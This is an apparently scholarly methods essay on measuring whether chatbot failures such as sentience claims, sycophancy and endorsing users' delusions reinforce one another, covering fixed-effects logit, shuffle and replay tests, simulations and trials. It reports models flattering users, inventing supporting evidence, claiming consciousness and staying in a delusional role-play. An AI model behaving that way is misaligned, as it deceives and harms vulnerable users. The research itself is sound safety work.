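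*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses a mixed-effects model to study sycophancy in AI models that handle images as well as text, but its random term is for the test question rather than the user. Differences between questions accounted for 46% of the variance in whether the final answer was sycophantic. If what people ask matters that much in real use, part of what looks like a user's propensity may come from their choice of subject.

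The closest analysis of real conversations, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), is about users' behaviour. It covers 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations in ShareChat and WildChat. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the cases where there was something to check. Those who had just questioned one answer seemed much more likely to question the next. Most of this apparent persistence came from some conversations containing more questioning throughout, which the v terms capture in the model above. The apparent lagged effect became much smaller once the analysis separated those differences from the order of the messages. A language model labelled the messages, and one person checked a sample of the labels.

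Moore and colleagues' logs could be used to fit the full model for chatbot failures, but 19 people are too few to estimate shared propensity well. Five of them contributed only one conversation, so their user terms couldn't be separated from their conversation terms. Even if the other 14 people's user terms were known exactly, a correlation of 0.6 between two behaviours would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The lagged coefficients would be far more precise because they would be estimated from hundreds of thousands of messages, but nearly half of those messages come from two people.

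## What remains when each user is compared only with themselves?

Mixed-effects models make an assumption about how propensities are distributed across users, which can bias the result if it is wrong. A *fixed effect*, a constant for each user that can take any value, needs no such assumption. The analyst removes it by comparing each user's conversations only with that user's other conversations, so lasting differences between users can't produce an association, however large they are.

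### Two conversations from one user

Suppose a user has had two conversations, and the chatbot claimed sentience in only one of them. In the conversation without the claim, the log-odds that the chatbot endorses a delusion are α, the user's constant. In the other, they are α + b, so the odds ratio for the effect of the claim is exp(b).

Now suppose that the chatbot endorsed a delusion in exactly one of the two conversations. This can happen in two ways, with these probabilities:

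Only in the conversation with the claim: exp(α + b) / [(1 + exp(α + b)) (1 + exp(α))]

Only in the other conversation: exp(α) / [(1 + exp(α + b)) (1 + exp(α))]

The denominators are the same, so the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(b). The user's constant has cancelled. The chance that the endorsement falls in the conversation with the claim is

exp(b) / (1 + exp(b))

for a user who rarely gets endorsements and for one who gets them all the time. This method is *conditional logit*. According to Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2025), in *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects*, Georg Rasch introduced the approach for educational tests in 1960, and Gary Chamberlain brought it to economics in 1980.

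Suppose a log contains 120 such users. If the endorsement occurred in the conversation with the claim for 60 of them and in the other conversation for the other 60, the odds ratio is 60/60 = 1. If the split is 90 to 30, the odds ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.0 to 4.5.

The same method works for users with more conversations. For example, a user might have ten conversations, three of which contain a claim and one of which contains an endorsement. If claims have no effect, the endorsement has a 30% chance of being in a conversation with a claim. If the odds ratio is 3, the chance is 9/16, or 56%.

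### Who drops out

The within-user estimate draws only on users whose chatbot claims sentience in some conversations but not others, and endorses delusions in some but not others. It therefore excludes anyone with only one conversation, as well as users whose chatbot endorses their delusions every time, who may be the people in most danger.

Comparing each user only with themselves leaves few users to estimate from. If the 100,000 conversations in the earlier example with two kinds of user came in pairs from 50,000 users, only about 530 users, or 1%, would have each behaviour in exactly one of their two conversations. Their endorsements would split evenly between conversations with and without a sentience claim, giving the correct odds ratio of 1, whereas the pooled analysis gave 6.2. But 512 of these users would be high-rate users, so if sentience claims affected high-rate users more strongly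 than others, the estimate would mostly describe the effect on high-rate users.

Detecting a modest effect therefore takes a large log. An analyst needs about 200 informative users for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5. In this example, that means about 19,000 users with two conversations each.

Cancelling the constants also removes the information about how common endorsements are. An odds ratio of 3 could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 50% to 75%, and conditional logit can't distinguish the two. *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models* (Greene, 2004) describes the same limitation in several related methods. To work out how many endorsements it would prevent by stopping sentience claims, a company would need a separate estimate of the underlying rates.

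### Estimating the constants instead of removing them

An ordinary logistic regression with a separate constant for each user doubles the estimated log odds ratio when each user has two conversations, so an odds ratio of 3 becomes 9.

Each of the 120 users had one endorsement in two conversations, so the best-fitting constant for each user makes the two predicted chances add up to 1. That requires α = −b/2, which puts the log-odds at b/2 in the conversation with the claim and at −b/2 in the other. Of the conversations with a claim, 75% contained the endorsement, which is odds of 3. The regression therefore sets exp(b/2) to 3 and reports an odds ratio of 9. Newey (2007) uses this doubling of b in his course notes as an example of how severe the bias can be. The correct odds ratio is 3, the square root of 9. Abrevaya (1997) showed in *The equivalence of two estimators of the fixed-effects logit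 model* that, with two observations per person, halving the estimate of b always gives the conditional logit estimate.

The doubling is a case of the *incidental-parameters problem*, which Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described in 1948. Every new user adds a constant to estimate, so the estimates of these constants don't become more precise as the log grows. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (Zhang, 2026) works through Neyman and Scott's own, simpler example, in which an analyst measures each person several times and estimates the variance around each person's own average. With two measurements per person, the standard estimate settles at half the true variance, however many people take part, because each average fits its two measurements too closely.

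Greene also found in simulations that the estimated standard errors are too small, so the inflated odds ratio would look more precise than it is. In a model closely related to logistic regression, he found that ignoring the differences between people was not necessarily worse than estimating a constant for each person.

The problem fades as each user contributes more observations. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) points out that it doesn't arise at all when the number of groups is fixed and each group keeps growing. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' logs contributed more than 20,000 messages each on average, so a separate constant for each of them would do little harm in an analysis of messages. The problem is serious in a company's log with millions of users and a few conversations each. For logs in between, *probitfe and logitfe*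 (2016) describes software that corrects the bias and allows a constant for each date.

### When past failures predict later ones

A different bias appears when the analyst includes the previous outcome as a predictor, which is the usual way to test whether one failure leads to the next. Suppose three of a user's ten replies contain a failure, in random order. The chance that the next reply contains a failure is 2/9 after a reply with a failure, because two of the other nine contain one, and 3/9 after a reply without a failure. A failure therefore seems to reduce the chance of another by 11 percentage points, although it has no effect.

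Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, derived this bias for linear models. It is approximately

−(1 + r) / (T − 1)

where r is the true coefficient on the previous outcome and T is the number of turns. With r = 0 and ten turns, the formula gives −1/9, as in the example.

The bias matters for conversations of ordinary length. The median conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs had about seven replies. Suppose one failure really raises the chance of another by 20 percentage points, and an analyst gives each conversation its own constant. With seven replies, the bias is −1.2/6 = −0.2, which cancels the whole effect in the estimate. More conversations of the same length wouldn't reduce the bias, but longer ones would.

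If nothing else is wrong with the analysis, the true strength of reinforcement should lie between the estimate that ignores users, which is too high, and the fixed-effects estimate, which is too low.

Leaving the previous outcome out of the regression doesn't always avoid this bias. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) explains that the bias affects any predictor that depends on past chance variation in the outcome, and *Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection* (2023) finds it in regressions that don't include past values of the outcome. The bias would arise if an analyst used earlier sentience claims to predict endorsements, and endorsements also made later sentience claims more likely.

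For yes-or-no outcomes, comparing the order of failures can avoid the bias. Among users with four replies, we can select those with no failure in the first reply, a failure in the last, and a failure in exactly one of the middle two. Their failures can follow two patterns, no-yes-no-yes or no-no-yes-yes. If each user has a fixed chance of failure, like the coin in the earlier comparison with Pólya's urn, the two patterns are equally likely. If one failure makes the next more likely, no-no-yes-yes is more common. The user's constant cancels again, so dividing the number of users with adjacent failures by the number with separated failures gives the odds ratio for the effect of one failure on the next reply. If 90 users have adjacent failures and 30 have separated ones, the odds ratio is 3.

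This comparison allows no predictors except earlier failures. In 2000, the economists Bo Honoré and Ekaterini Kyriazidou extended it to models with other predictors, such as the length of the user's message. *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (Honoré and Weidner, 2020) explains that this method works only with sequences in which those predictors have the same values at certain turns. Exact matches on message length would be rare, and with near matches the estimate improves slowly as the sample grows. The number of the reply never repeats, so it could never match. Honoré and Weidner derive equations that hold for any value of the user's constant and don't require matching. These equations still require at least four turns and the assumption that earlier outcomes don't influence the other predictors. A user's messages often respond to earlier failures, which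 would break this assumption.

*Simultaneity in Binary Outcome Models with an Application to Employment for Couples* (Honoré, Hu and colleagues, 2022) models two outcomes together: whether a wife is working and whether her husband is. Each spouse has their own constant, so the same model could be applied to a chatbot's sentience claims and endorsements. The data cover about a million American couples, each followed for four consecutive months. When the model ignored the constants, a wife who was working one month had roughly 108 times the odds of working the next month as one who was not. The effects of past employment were much smaller once the analysis accounted for the constants.

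Removing the constants in this way also removes the link between the two spouses in the same month, which in a chat log would be the co-occurrence of two failures in the same reply. Honoré and colleagues needed a different set of equations to estimate that link.

### What still varies within a user

A fixed effect removes only what stays the same for a user. In the earlier example, a user is in crisis in 10% of weeks. If the chances of each behaviour (50% in a crisis week, 5% otherwise) apply to each conversation, a conditional logit that compares conversations from different weeks would give an odds ratio of about 5, entirely because of the user's temporary state.

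One remedy is to fit a separate constant for each week of each user. The analyst then compares a conversation containing a sentience claim only with others from the same user in the same week, and the odds ratio in this example falls to 1. A crisis that lasts one evening would still confound the comparison, and a constant for each day would discard most of the data, since few people have several conversations with a chatbot every day. Even with weekly constants, someone with 50 conversations spread evenly over a year has about one a week, so there is usually no other conversation to compare it with.

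If a user worsens steadily, the model can include both a constant and a slope for that user. Dano and colleagues show that conditional logit can remove both if there are at least four equally spaced observations. With four conversations, conditional logit compares users whose endorsements fell in the first and fourth with users whose endorsements fell in the second and third. Adding the previous outcome to the model rules out this comparison, though other methods may still work.

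A change of topic can also make both behaviours more likely at once, as when a user switches from asking about taxes to role-play. Comparing only conversations that open with similar requests would reduce this problem.

A new version of the model has a similar effect. If a release halfway through the log raised the rate of each behaviour from 2% of conversations to 10%, the odds ratio within every user would be about 1.5. Such changes are hard to rule out in real data. In the Claude.ai feedback data, disempowerment potential rose mainly after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to either model. Comparing only conversations with the same model version would remove this source of association.

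Conversation length probably causes the largest error. Suppose each behaviour appears at random in 1% of replies, and every user has one conversation with 100 replies and one with five. When each behaviour appears in just one of a user's conversations, both will usually be in the long one, which produces an odds ratio of about 17. A safer analysis would use only the first five replies of each conversation.

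### Comparing the moments before a failure with other moments

Epidemiologists use the *case-crossover design* to study whether brief exposures trigger sudden events, for example whether heavy exertion can bring on a heart attack. They compare what a patient did just before the attack with what the same patient did during a similar period without one.

For a chatbot, the event could be an endorsement of a delusion. The analyst checks the ten replies before the endorsement for a sentience claim, then checks ten replies at the same point in another of the user's conversations that week. Suppose 150 users each had one endorsement. A claim appeared only before the endorsement for 80 users, only in the comparison period for 40, and in both periods or neither for the other 30. The odds ratio is 80/40 = 2. This is again a conditional logit, but it accounts for the order of events and doesn't require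 a full record of the user's other conversations.

The choice of comparison period can bias the result. If the analyst always chose earlier periods and the chatbot claimed sentience more often each month, claims would seem to trigger endorsements. Choosing periods from the same week reduces this problem. It doesn't remove confounding by a role-play that began 20 replies before the endorsement and caused both behaviours.

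Checking the ten replies after the endorsement can help detect a shared cause, such as a mood or a role-play that raises both behaviours for an hour. With a shared cause, sentience claims should be about as common after the endorsement as before it. If claims lead to endorsements but not the reverse, claims should be more common before. The check can't distinguish a shared cause from a loop in which each behaviour leads to the other.

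### Changes that earlier conversations caused

Fixed effects can also remove part of a real loop. Suppose a woman has 20 conversations before the chatbot first claims to be sentient, and it endorses a delusion in one of them. The claim changes what she believes. Over her next 20 conversations, the chatbot repeats the claim in ten, and it endorses a delusion in two of those ten and in two of the other ten.

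If the analyst compares all 40 conversations, endorsements appear in 20% of those with a claim and 10% of the rest. If the analyst uses separate constants for the months before and after the first claim, both rates are 20% and the association disappears, even though the first claim led to three extra endorsements. Constants for shorter periods remove more of the temporary states unrelated to the chatbot, but also more of the slow change that the chatbot caused. The log would look the same if the woman had lost her job in the week of the first claim and that had caused the extra endorsements instead.

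Influence in the other direction can reverse the result. Suppose an endorsement on Monday raises the chance of a sentience claim on Tuesday from 20% to 40%, while claims have no effect on endorsements. Users whose endorsement was on Monday then tend to have their claim on Tuesday, so the two behaviours occur in different conversations. Conditional logit gives an odds ratio of about 0.58, which wrongly suggests that claims make endorsements less likely.

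Memory features make this kind of carry-over more likely, because they add notes from one conversation to the text the chatbot reads in the next. Suppose a sentience claim triples the odds of an endorsement in the same conversation and, through memory, doubles them in the following one. For users whose claim came in the second of their two conversations, the first is unaffected and the odds ratio is 3. For users whose claim came in the first, the second is affected too, and the odds ratio is 3/2 = 1.5. With 60 informative users of each kind, the combined split is 81 to 39, for an odds ratio of about 2.1.

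The gap between 1.5 and 3 suggests that something carries over between conversations. This could be the chatbot's memory, the user's memory or a crisis that faded slowly. Restricting the analysis to conversations with memory switched off would remove only the effect of the chatbot's memory. Akbulut and colleagues' experiment suggested that the user's memory may matter just as much.

### Which datasets follow the same user?

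All these comparisons require a user ID that stays the same across conversations, the time of each message, the model version and any hidden instructions. For a chatbot with memory, they also require the notes it had at the start of each conversation. Few datasets come close to including all of this. Users may also delete conversations that embarrassed them, which would leave gaps in the data.

| Data | Link between a user's conversations | Possible comparison |
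|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | None | Turns within a conversation |
| WildChat | Scrambled internet address | Conversations from the same address |
| Claude.ai sample | None, as researchers saw single transcripts | Turns within a conversation, with new ratings |
| Logs from Moore and colleagues | Participant | Conversations and turns, for 19 people |
| Bing Copilot records used by Hicke and Tomlinson | User, over six months | Conversations, with labels for failures |

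LMSYS-Chat-1M shows which turns belong to the same conversation, and each conversation presumably has one user. Zeng and colleagues could therefore have given each conversation its own constant when they studied apologies and hostility, but they didn't. Doing so would have removed the effects of the user's lasting hostility, the choice of model and any jailbreak in the opening message. However, the conversations were very short, averaging about three pairs of a reply and a following message, so the biases from past outcomes would have been severe.

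Shared accounts weaken within-user comparisons even when a dataset has user identifiers. If a high-rate user and a low-rate user from the earlier example share an account equally, the odds ratio within it is about 2.3, although neither behaviour affects the other. A fixed effect for the account can't remove differences between the people who use it. One person with several accounts is less of a problem, because each account still contains only that person's conversations, but there are fewer to compare within each account. WildChat's IP addresses can cause both problems.

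A company can link conversations without showing them to outsiders. In the example with 120 users, the result depends on only two counts, 90 and 30. The company could label conversations inside its own systems, link them with a temporary code, publish the counts and delete the code. The code should depend on a secret key, because if it were just a hash of an IP address, somebody could hash all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for matches.

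The company could also add a little random noise to each count to hide whether any particular person is included. If noise changed 90 and 30 to 87 and 33, the odds ratio would fall from 3 to 2.6, which is well within the original confidence interval. Separate counts for each model version, topic and type of user would be more informative, but many would be small, and the same noise would distort them much more.

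## Does reinforcement remain when the user's side is held constant?

Comparing users only with themselves doesn't remove influences that change over time, such as a crisis or a new topic. An analyst can hold more constant by checking whether failures within one conversation follow each other more closely than expected by chance. In an experiment, a researcher can hold even more constant by fixing the user's messages or randomly changing the chatbot's replies.

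### Shuffling the replies

In a *shuffle test*, an analyst counts how often one failure comes directly after another, then randomly shuffles the conversation's replies thousands of times, recounting each time. Every shuffled version contains as many failures as the real conversation, so a user's high average failure rate can't produce a difference between the real and shuffled counts.

For example, 1,000 conversations might each have ten replies, three of which contain a failure. Shuffling produces about 600 adjacent pairs of failures, and 95% of shuffles give between 562 and 638. If the real conversations contain 700 such pairs, the failures are closer together than expected by chance. Nickell's bias in short conversations doesn't affect this comparison, because the shuffled conversations have it too.

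The test also works for two different behaviours. If a conversation of 20 replies has four with a sentience claim and five others with an endorsement of a delusion, an endorsement comes directly after a claim once per shuffle on average, and a claim comes directly after an endorsement equally often. If the real conversations averaged 1.5 in the first direction and 1 in the other, sentience claims might be leading to endorsements. But a story in which the character wakes up before it reveals the user's destiny would give the same result.

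A shuffle test detects reinforcement that fades within a few replies but can miss reinforcement that lasts. In Pólya's urn, drawing a colour makes that colour more likely in later draws, but every order of the same draws is equally likely, so the test finds no reinforcement. A chatbot that was influenced equally by all its earlier replies could behave in much the same way.

The test can also indicate a loop that doesn't exist. Suppose a user grows agitated halfway through a conversation of 20 replies, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Each of the first ten replies has a 5% chance of containing a failure, and each of the last ten has a 45% chance. No failure affects another, but such conversations contain 1.87 adjacent pairs of failures on average, compared with 1.15 after the replies are shuffled.

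Shuffling the first ten replies and the last ten separately would remove this difference. But an analyst rarely knows when a user's state changed, so they would have to shuffle within short blocks throughout the conversation. That reduces the effect of slow changes, but it also hides any loop that lasts longer than a block.

### Two-way influence in 19 people's logs

*Technological folie à deux* proposes a loop called *bidirectional belief amplification*. Its title refers to the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In this loop, a user expresses a belief and the chatbot validates it, partly because its training rewarded replies that people liked. People tend to favour information that confirms what they think, so the user becomes more convinced and writes more boldly. The chatbot then generates its next reply from text that includes those bolder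 messages.

The proposal includes user vulnerability in the loop. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so each round of validation may affect them more. The supporting simulation had 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, and the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. GPT-4o-mini played both sides, so the amplification the researchers found shows only how two copies of a language model affect each other, and people may react differently.

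Mehta and colleagues looked for the same loop in the logs of the 19 harmed users. A language model had labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The researchers tested whether adding the chatbot's past messages to the user's own improved predictions of the user's next message. Economists call such an improvement *Granger causality*, although it doesn't establish a cause.

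Their model has four paths of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages. Each path has a running total of influence, which grows with every delusional message and then decays:

influence now = e^(−λ) × (influence one turn earlier + new delusional messages)

The constant λ sets how fast the influence fades. The model multiplies each total by a coefficient β and adds the result to the log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion. The totals reset to zero when a new conversation starts.

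The published averages give the effect of a single delusional message on the odds that later messages will also be delusional.

| Path | Next message | Second message | Fifth message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 3.5 times | 1.3 times | no change |
| Chatbot to user | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.02 times |
| User to own messages | 2.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot to own messages | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |

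For a typical participant, one delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7% to 21%. One delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from 5% to 8%. The first increase is much smaller than the 290-fold increase in odds that the coefficient for the user's influence (5.68) would imply on its own, because most of that influence decays before the chatbot's next reply.

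The chatbot's influence on itself fades slowly, with a half-life of 2.5 replies, so the effects of successive delusional replies add up. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this influence alone multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by at least 7.4. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover from a bad reply as well as avoid one.

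Removing the path from chatbot to user made the model fit much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it might be due to confounding.

The model allows for differences between users by giving each participant their own baseline rates and their own strength of influence on every path. The chatbot's influence on the user varied less in strength between participants than the user's influence on the chatbot. If the estimates are right, the chatbot influenced nearly all of these users to some extent, but 19 participants are too few to measure well how much this influence varies between people.

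The statistical model has no separate term for each conversation. Suppose half of a user's conversations are about tax and never contain a reply that endorses a delusion, while in the other half every reply has a 50% chance of endorsing one, regardless of the previous replies. Across all the user's conversations, the chance of an endorsement is 50% after a reply that contains one and about 17% after a reply that doesn't. This gives an odds ratio of 5, even though earlier replies have no effect on later ones. Some of the estimated reinforcement could therefore come from differences between conversations, such as one being a long role-play.

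The labels may add to this, because the labelling model also saw the preceding messages. Mehta and colleagues treated the labels as correct, although about a quarter of the chatbot messages and a third of the user messages marked as delusional were false alarms according to the majority of human raters.

### What the logs can't show

A change in the user's mental state can also make the chatbot's messages predict the user's later ones. Suppose a woman is becoming manic over several hours. Labelling each of her messages "delusional" or "not delusional" captures only part of how ill she is. The chatbot's replies respond to details the labels omit, so they contain additional information about her state and can improve predictions of her next message even if they have no effect on her.

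The sample also includes only people who reported harm. The chatbot's estimated influence might be much weaker among users who ignored similar flattery. The model covers only one behaviour. Even if endorsing a delusion makes further endorsements more likely, a sentience claim does not necessarily do so.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured causes could affect their results. In their paper, they call the findings the first quantitative evidence that such loops can form, but in their online summary they say more cautiously that the findings are "consistent with feedback loops".

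### Replaying a conversation with a different past

A language model generates its reply from the text it receives, so a researcher can give it any earlier conversation. In a *replay test*, the researcher keeps the final user message the same and varies the earlier conversation. If the replies differ more than they do between repeated runs of the same conversation, the earlier conversation caused the difference.

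*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on five models. One researcher had a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers then gave each model no history, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by a test message. They presented the chatbot's side of the history as the model's own earlier replies.

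Twelve test messages were the same at all three lengths. In one, the user proposed to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as validating a delusion, and four protective ones, such as expressing concern for the user.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. It denied being conscious when it had no history but called itself "an emergent mind" when given the full history. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score also rose with longer histories. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average risk, 1.91, but it already scored 1.65 with no history, so most of its risk didn't depend on the earlier conversation.

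Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant averaged risk scores of only 0.26 and 0.12, and their protective scores rose as the history grew. They often used the relationship built in the conversation to make a warning easier for Lee to accept. A long delusional conversation can therefore make later failures more likely with one model but help another detect that something is wrong.

The four risky behaviours tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently they did so, was 0.88). All the models responded to the same fictional user, so differences between users can't explain this pattern. It reflects differences between models, test messages and lengths of history. Praise for the user didn't consistently follow the pattern, which is a reason not to treat flattery as a sign of every other failure.

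The study doesn't show that the chatbot's earlier failures caused the later ones, because Lee's messages changed along with the chatbot's. By the end of the full history, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee had come to believe he could edit reality. Either change could have affected the next reply. The raters also knew how much history each model had received, and the researchers collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message.

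*DelusionEval*, the replay test based on real logs, uses 589 stretches of up to 20 messages. After each test, Moore and colleagues discarded the model's reply and put the original chatbot's answer in the history for the next test, so an early mistake by the model couldn't affect its later results.

The researchers also added older messages from the same conversations before these stretches. With 350 more messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in response to suicidal messages 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Only long conversations have that many earlier messages, so part of the rise could come from which conversations remained in the comparison. Additional analyses of delusional behaviours and of discouraging violence avoided this problem by using the same stretches at every length.

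The added history again contained both sides of the conversation. To separate the effect of the history's length from that of the chatbot's earlier conduct, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression that included the share of earlier chatbot replies that showed the same behaviour. With that share held constant, every 100 additional messages raised the rate of relationship-related behaviours by about six percentage points and of delusional ones by about four, and lowered the rate at which the chatbot discouraged harm by about four. The effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm weren't distinguishable from zero.

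Some of the length effect therefore comes from something other than earlier examples of the same failure, possibly the user's earlier messages or different failures by the chatbot. The regression includes neither, so it can't show whether a sentience claim makes a later endorsement of a delusion more likely.

The reasoning text from a large Qwen model suggests that a history can affect a reply by leading the model to classify a possibly sincere message as role-play. A user wanted to tell the world about the chatbot's "inception". The model's reasoning treated the earlier romantic exchange as an established fiction and concluded that it could stay in character without making a false claim. Its reply then described telling the world as the mission it had been born for.

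A bad conversation history doesn't always lead to another bad reply, however. Given the same transcripts, GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in 36.7% of the relevant tests and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. Even GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours in only 50.3% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. Some of this drop is expected because the researchers selected stretches where the original replies were especially bad, and a new attempt would usually be less extreme. The original chatbots may also have had hidden instructions or memories that the replay left out.

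Replay tests usually send messages to a model through its API, the interface for programmers, so the results may not apply to the chat app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, split between the API and the chat app, and finds large differences. One API model also reversed its behaviour within two months. A replay result therefore applies to a particular version and interface.

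A more informative replay test would vary the two sides of the earlier conversation separately. Researchers could keep every user message and replace only the chatbot's sentience claims with honest answers, then compare how often the model endorses a delusion at the end. They could also keep the claims and make the user's messages less delusional. Some edited conversations would sound odd, since a user might thank the chatbot for a confession that had been removed. Changing only one claim, shortly before the final message, would reduce this problem.

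Even this test would cover only the part of the loop that runs through the model's context. The test fixes the final user message, so it can't show whether a sentience claim would have led a real person to write something different.

### Identical users who still spiral

A simulation can include the user's reaction while removing all differences between users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates perfectly rational users who all begin 50% sure of a false claim, such as that vaccines are dangerous, and assume the chatbot is impartial.

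In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, chosen at random but weighted by how strongly she believes each side. The chatbot then gives her one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true piece at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she just stated.

Each piece of evidence changes the odds of the claim by a factor of 1.5. If the user first says that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot agrees, her belief rises from 50% to 60%. She is now more likely to repeat the claim in the next round, which prompts more support for it. Once she has received 12 more pieces of evidence for the claim than against it, she is over 99% sure, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

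They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Almost no users spiralled with a fully impartial chatbot, but half did with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, while the other half became just as sure of the truth. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

To check that the loop mattered, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, whatever the user had said. Its errors misled some users, but it caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every level tested. Sycophancy could still cause spirals, though much less often, when the chatbot used only true evidence or when the user knew it might be sycophantic.

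A spiral can therefore occur without differences between users. All the simulated users follow the same rules, so only chance determines which of them end up deluded. After 100 rounds with a fully sycophantic chatbot, about half the users would receive support for the false claim in nearly every reply, and the others in almost none. An analyst who saw only the later rounds might infer a lasting difference between the users and describe the first group as prone to delusions.

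The share of simulated users who spiral depends on the researchers' choice of starting beliefs, strength of evidence and number of rounds, so it is a poor guide to how often users spiral in real logs. The simulation contains only one false belief, so it doesn't test whether one kind of failure leads to another.

### Trials with real users

Randomised trials can show how a chatbot's behaviour affects real people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot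 and problematic use of it.

The neutral and engaging voices are the most relevant comparison, because both groups spoke to the chatbot and the main difference was its manner. After adjustment for daily use, emotional dependence was lower with either voice than with text, and slightly lower with the engaging voice (coefficient −0.11) than with the neutral one (−0.07). This is little evidence that a warmer chatbot makes the average user more dependent within a month.

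Adjusting this result for daily use may have distorted the estimated effect of the chatbot version, because daily use was a mediator. People assigned to the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 5.6 minutes for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers didn't randomly assign how much each person used it, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. *Technological folie à deux* attributes the poor outcomes of heavy use in this research to a subset of the most isolated participants. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them.

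The trial also found that people's loneliness and emotional dependence at the start strongly predicted their levels at the end, with coefficients of 0.88 for loneliness and 0.76 for emotional dependence. This mainly means that lonely people tended to stay lonely and dependent people tended to stay dependent. It doesn't show that the chatbot affected vulnerable people more strongly.

To find out, the researchers would have to compare the effect of the assigned chatbot on vulnerable and less vulnerable participants. For example, the engaging voice might hypothetically raise average dependence by 0.6 points, from 2.0 to 2.6, among people who were lonely at the start, and by 0.1 points, from 1.3 to 1.4, among the rest. If average dependence were instead 2.0 in the lonely group and 1.3 in the other group with either voice, loneliness would still predict dependence, but the voice would have no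 effect.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, states that the preregistered questions concerned the voice and the type of conversation. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues report that people with stronger attachment tendencies were lonelier at the end and that those who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. These findings are also correlations, and do not show that the assigned chatbot affected these groups differently. Participants gave their initial dependence score after a week of using the chatbot, and that use may already have affected the score.

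The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't measure the effect of using one compared with not using one. Participants averaged only about five minutes of use a day, far less than the long conversations in which delusional spirals seem to develop. Akbulut and colleagues' trial of chatbot memory also used short daily conversations. Both trials mainly measured outcomes for the participants, so neither shows whether one kind of chatbot failure led to another.

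### Replacing one reply at random

A company could test this directly by replacing some of its chatbot's failures at random. When a detector finds the first sentience claim in a conversation, before the user sees it, the system could send the claim to half the users and an honest answer to the other half. Researchers would then count later endorsements of delusions in both groups. Random assignment would balance the mix of users, their moods and stories, and the chatbot's earlier failures, because it would happen after the user's message and the chatbot's draft were written.

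Suppose the system finds sentience claims in 10,000 conversations, one per user, and replaces half of them with an honest answer. If a later endorsement occurs in 15% of the 5,000 conversations that keep the claim and in 12% of the 5,000 with the honest answer, the claim raised the rate by an estimated three percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 4.3 points. The 12% would have occurred anyway, because of the users, the earlier conversation, the model's tendencies or later sentience claims.

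The researchers should follow every conversation for the same period, including those that end early, because the claim may affect which users stay. Whoever labels the later replies shouldn't see the original claim or its replacement, because either could influence the labels.

The test should count a different failure from the one it replaces, because sentience claims that lead only to more sentience claims can't explain why those claims occur together with endorsements or poor responses to a crisis. The researchers could also run the experiment in reverse, replacing endorsements and counting later sentience claims.

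To learn whether vulnerability strengthens the reinforcement loop, researchers could rate each user's vulnerability from messages written before the claim, then estimate the claim's effect separately for more and less vulnerable users.

A larger experiment could separate the two routes of the loop by changing what the user sees and what the model later receives as context.

| | The model's context contains the claim | The model's context contains the honest answer |
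|---|---|---|
| The user sees the claim | Both routes remain | Only the user's reaction remains |
| The user sees the honest answer | Only the model's context remains | Neither route remains |

Asking about a sentence that the model had never received would cause confusion, so this version would suit short follow-up periods or paid volunteers better than ordinary users.

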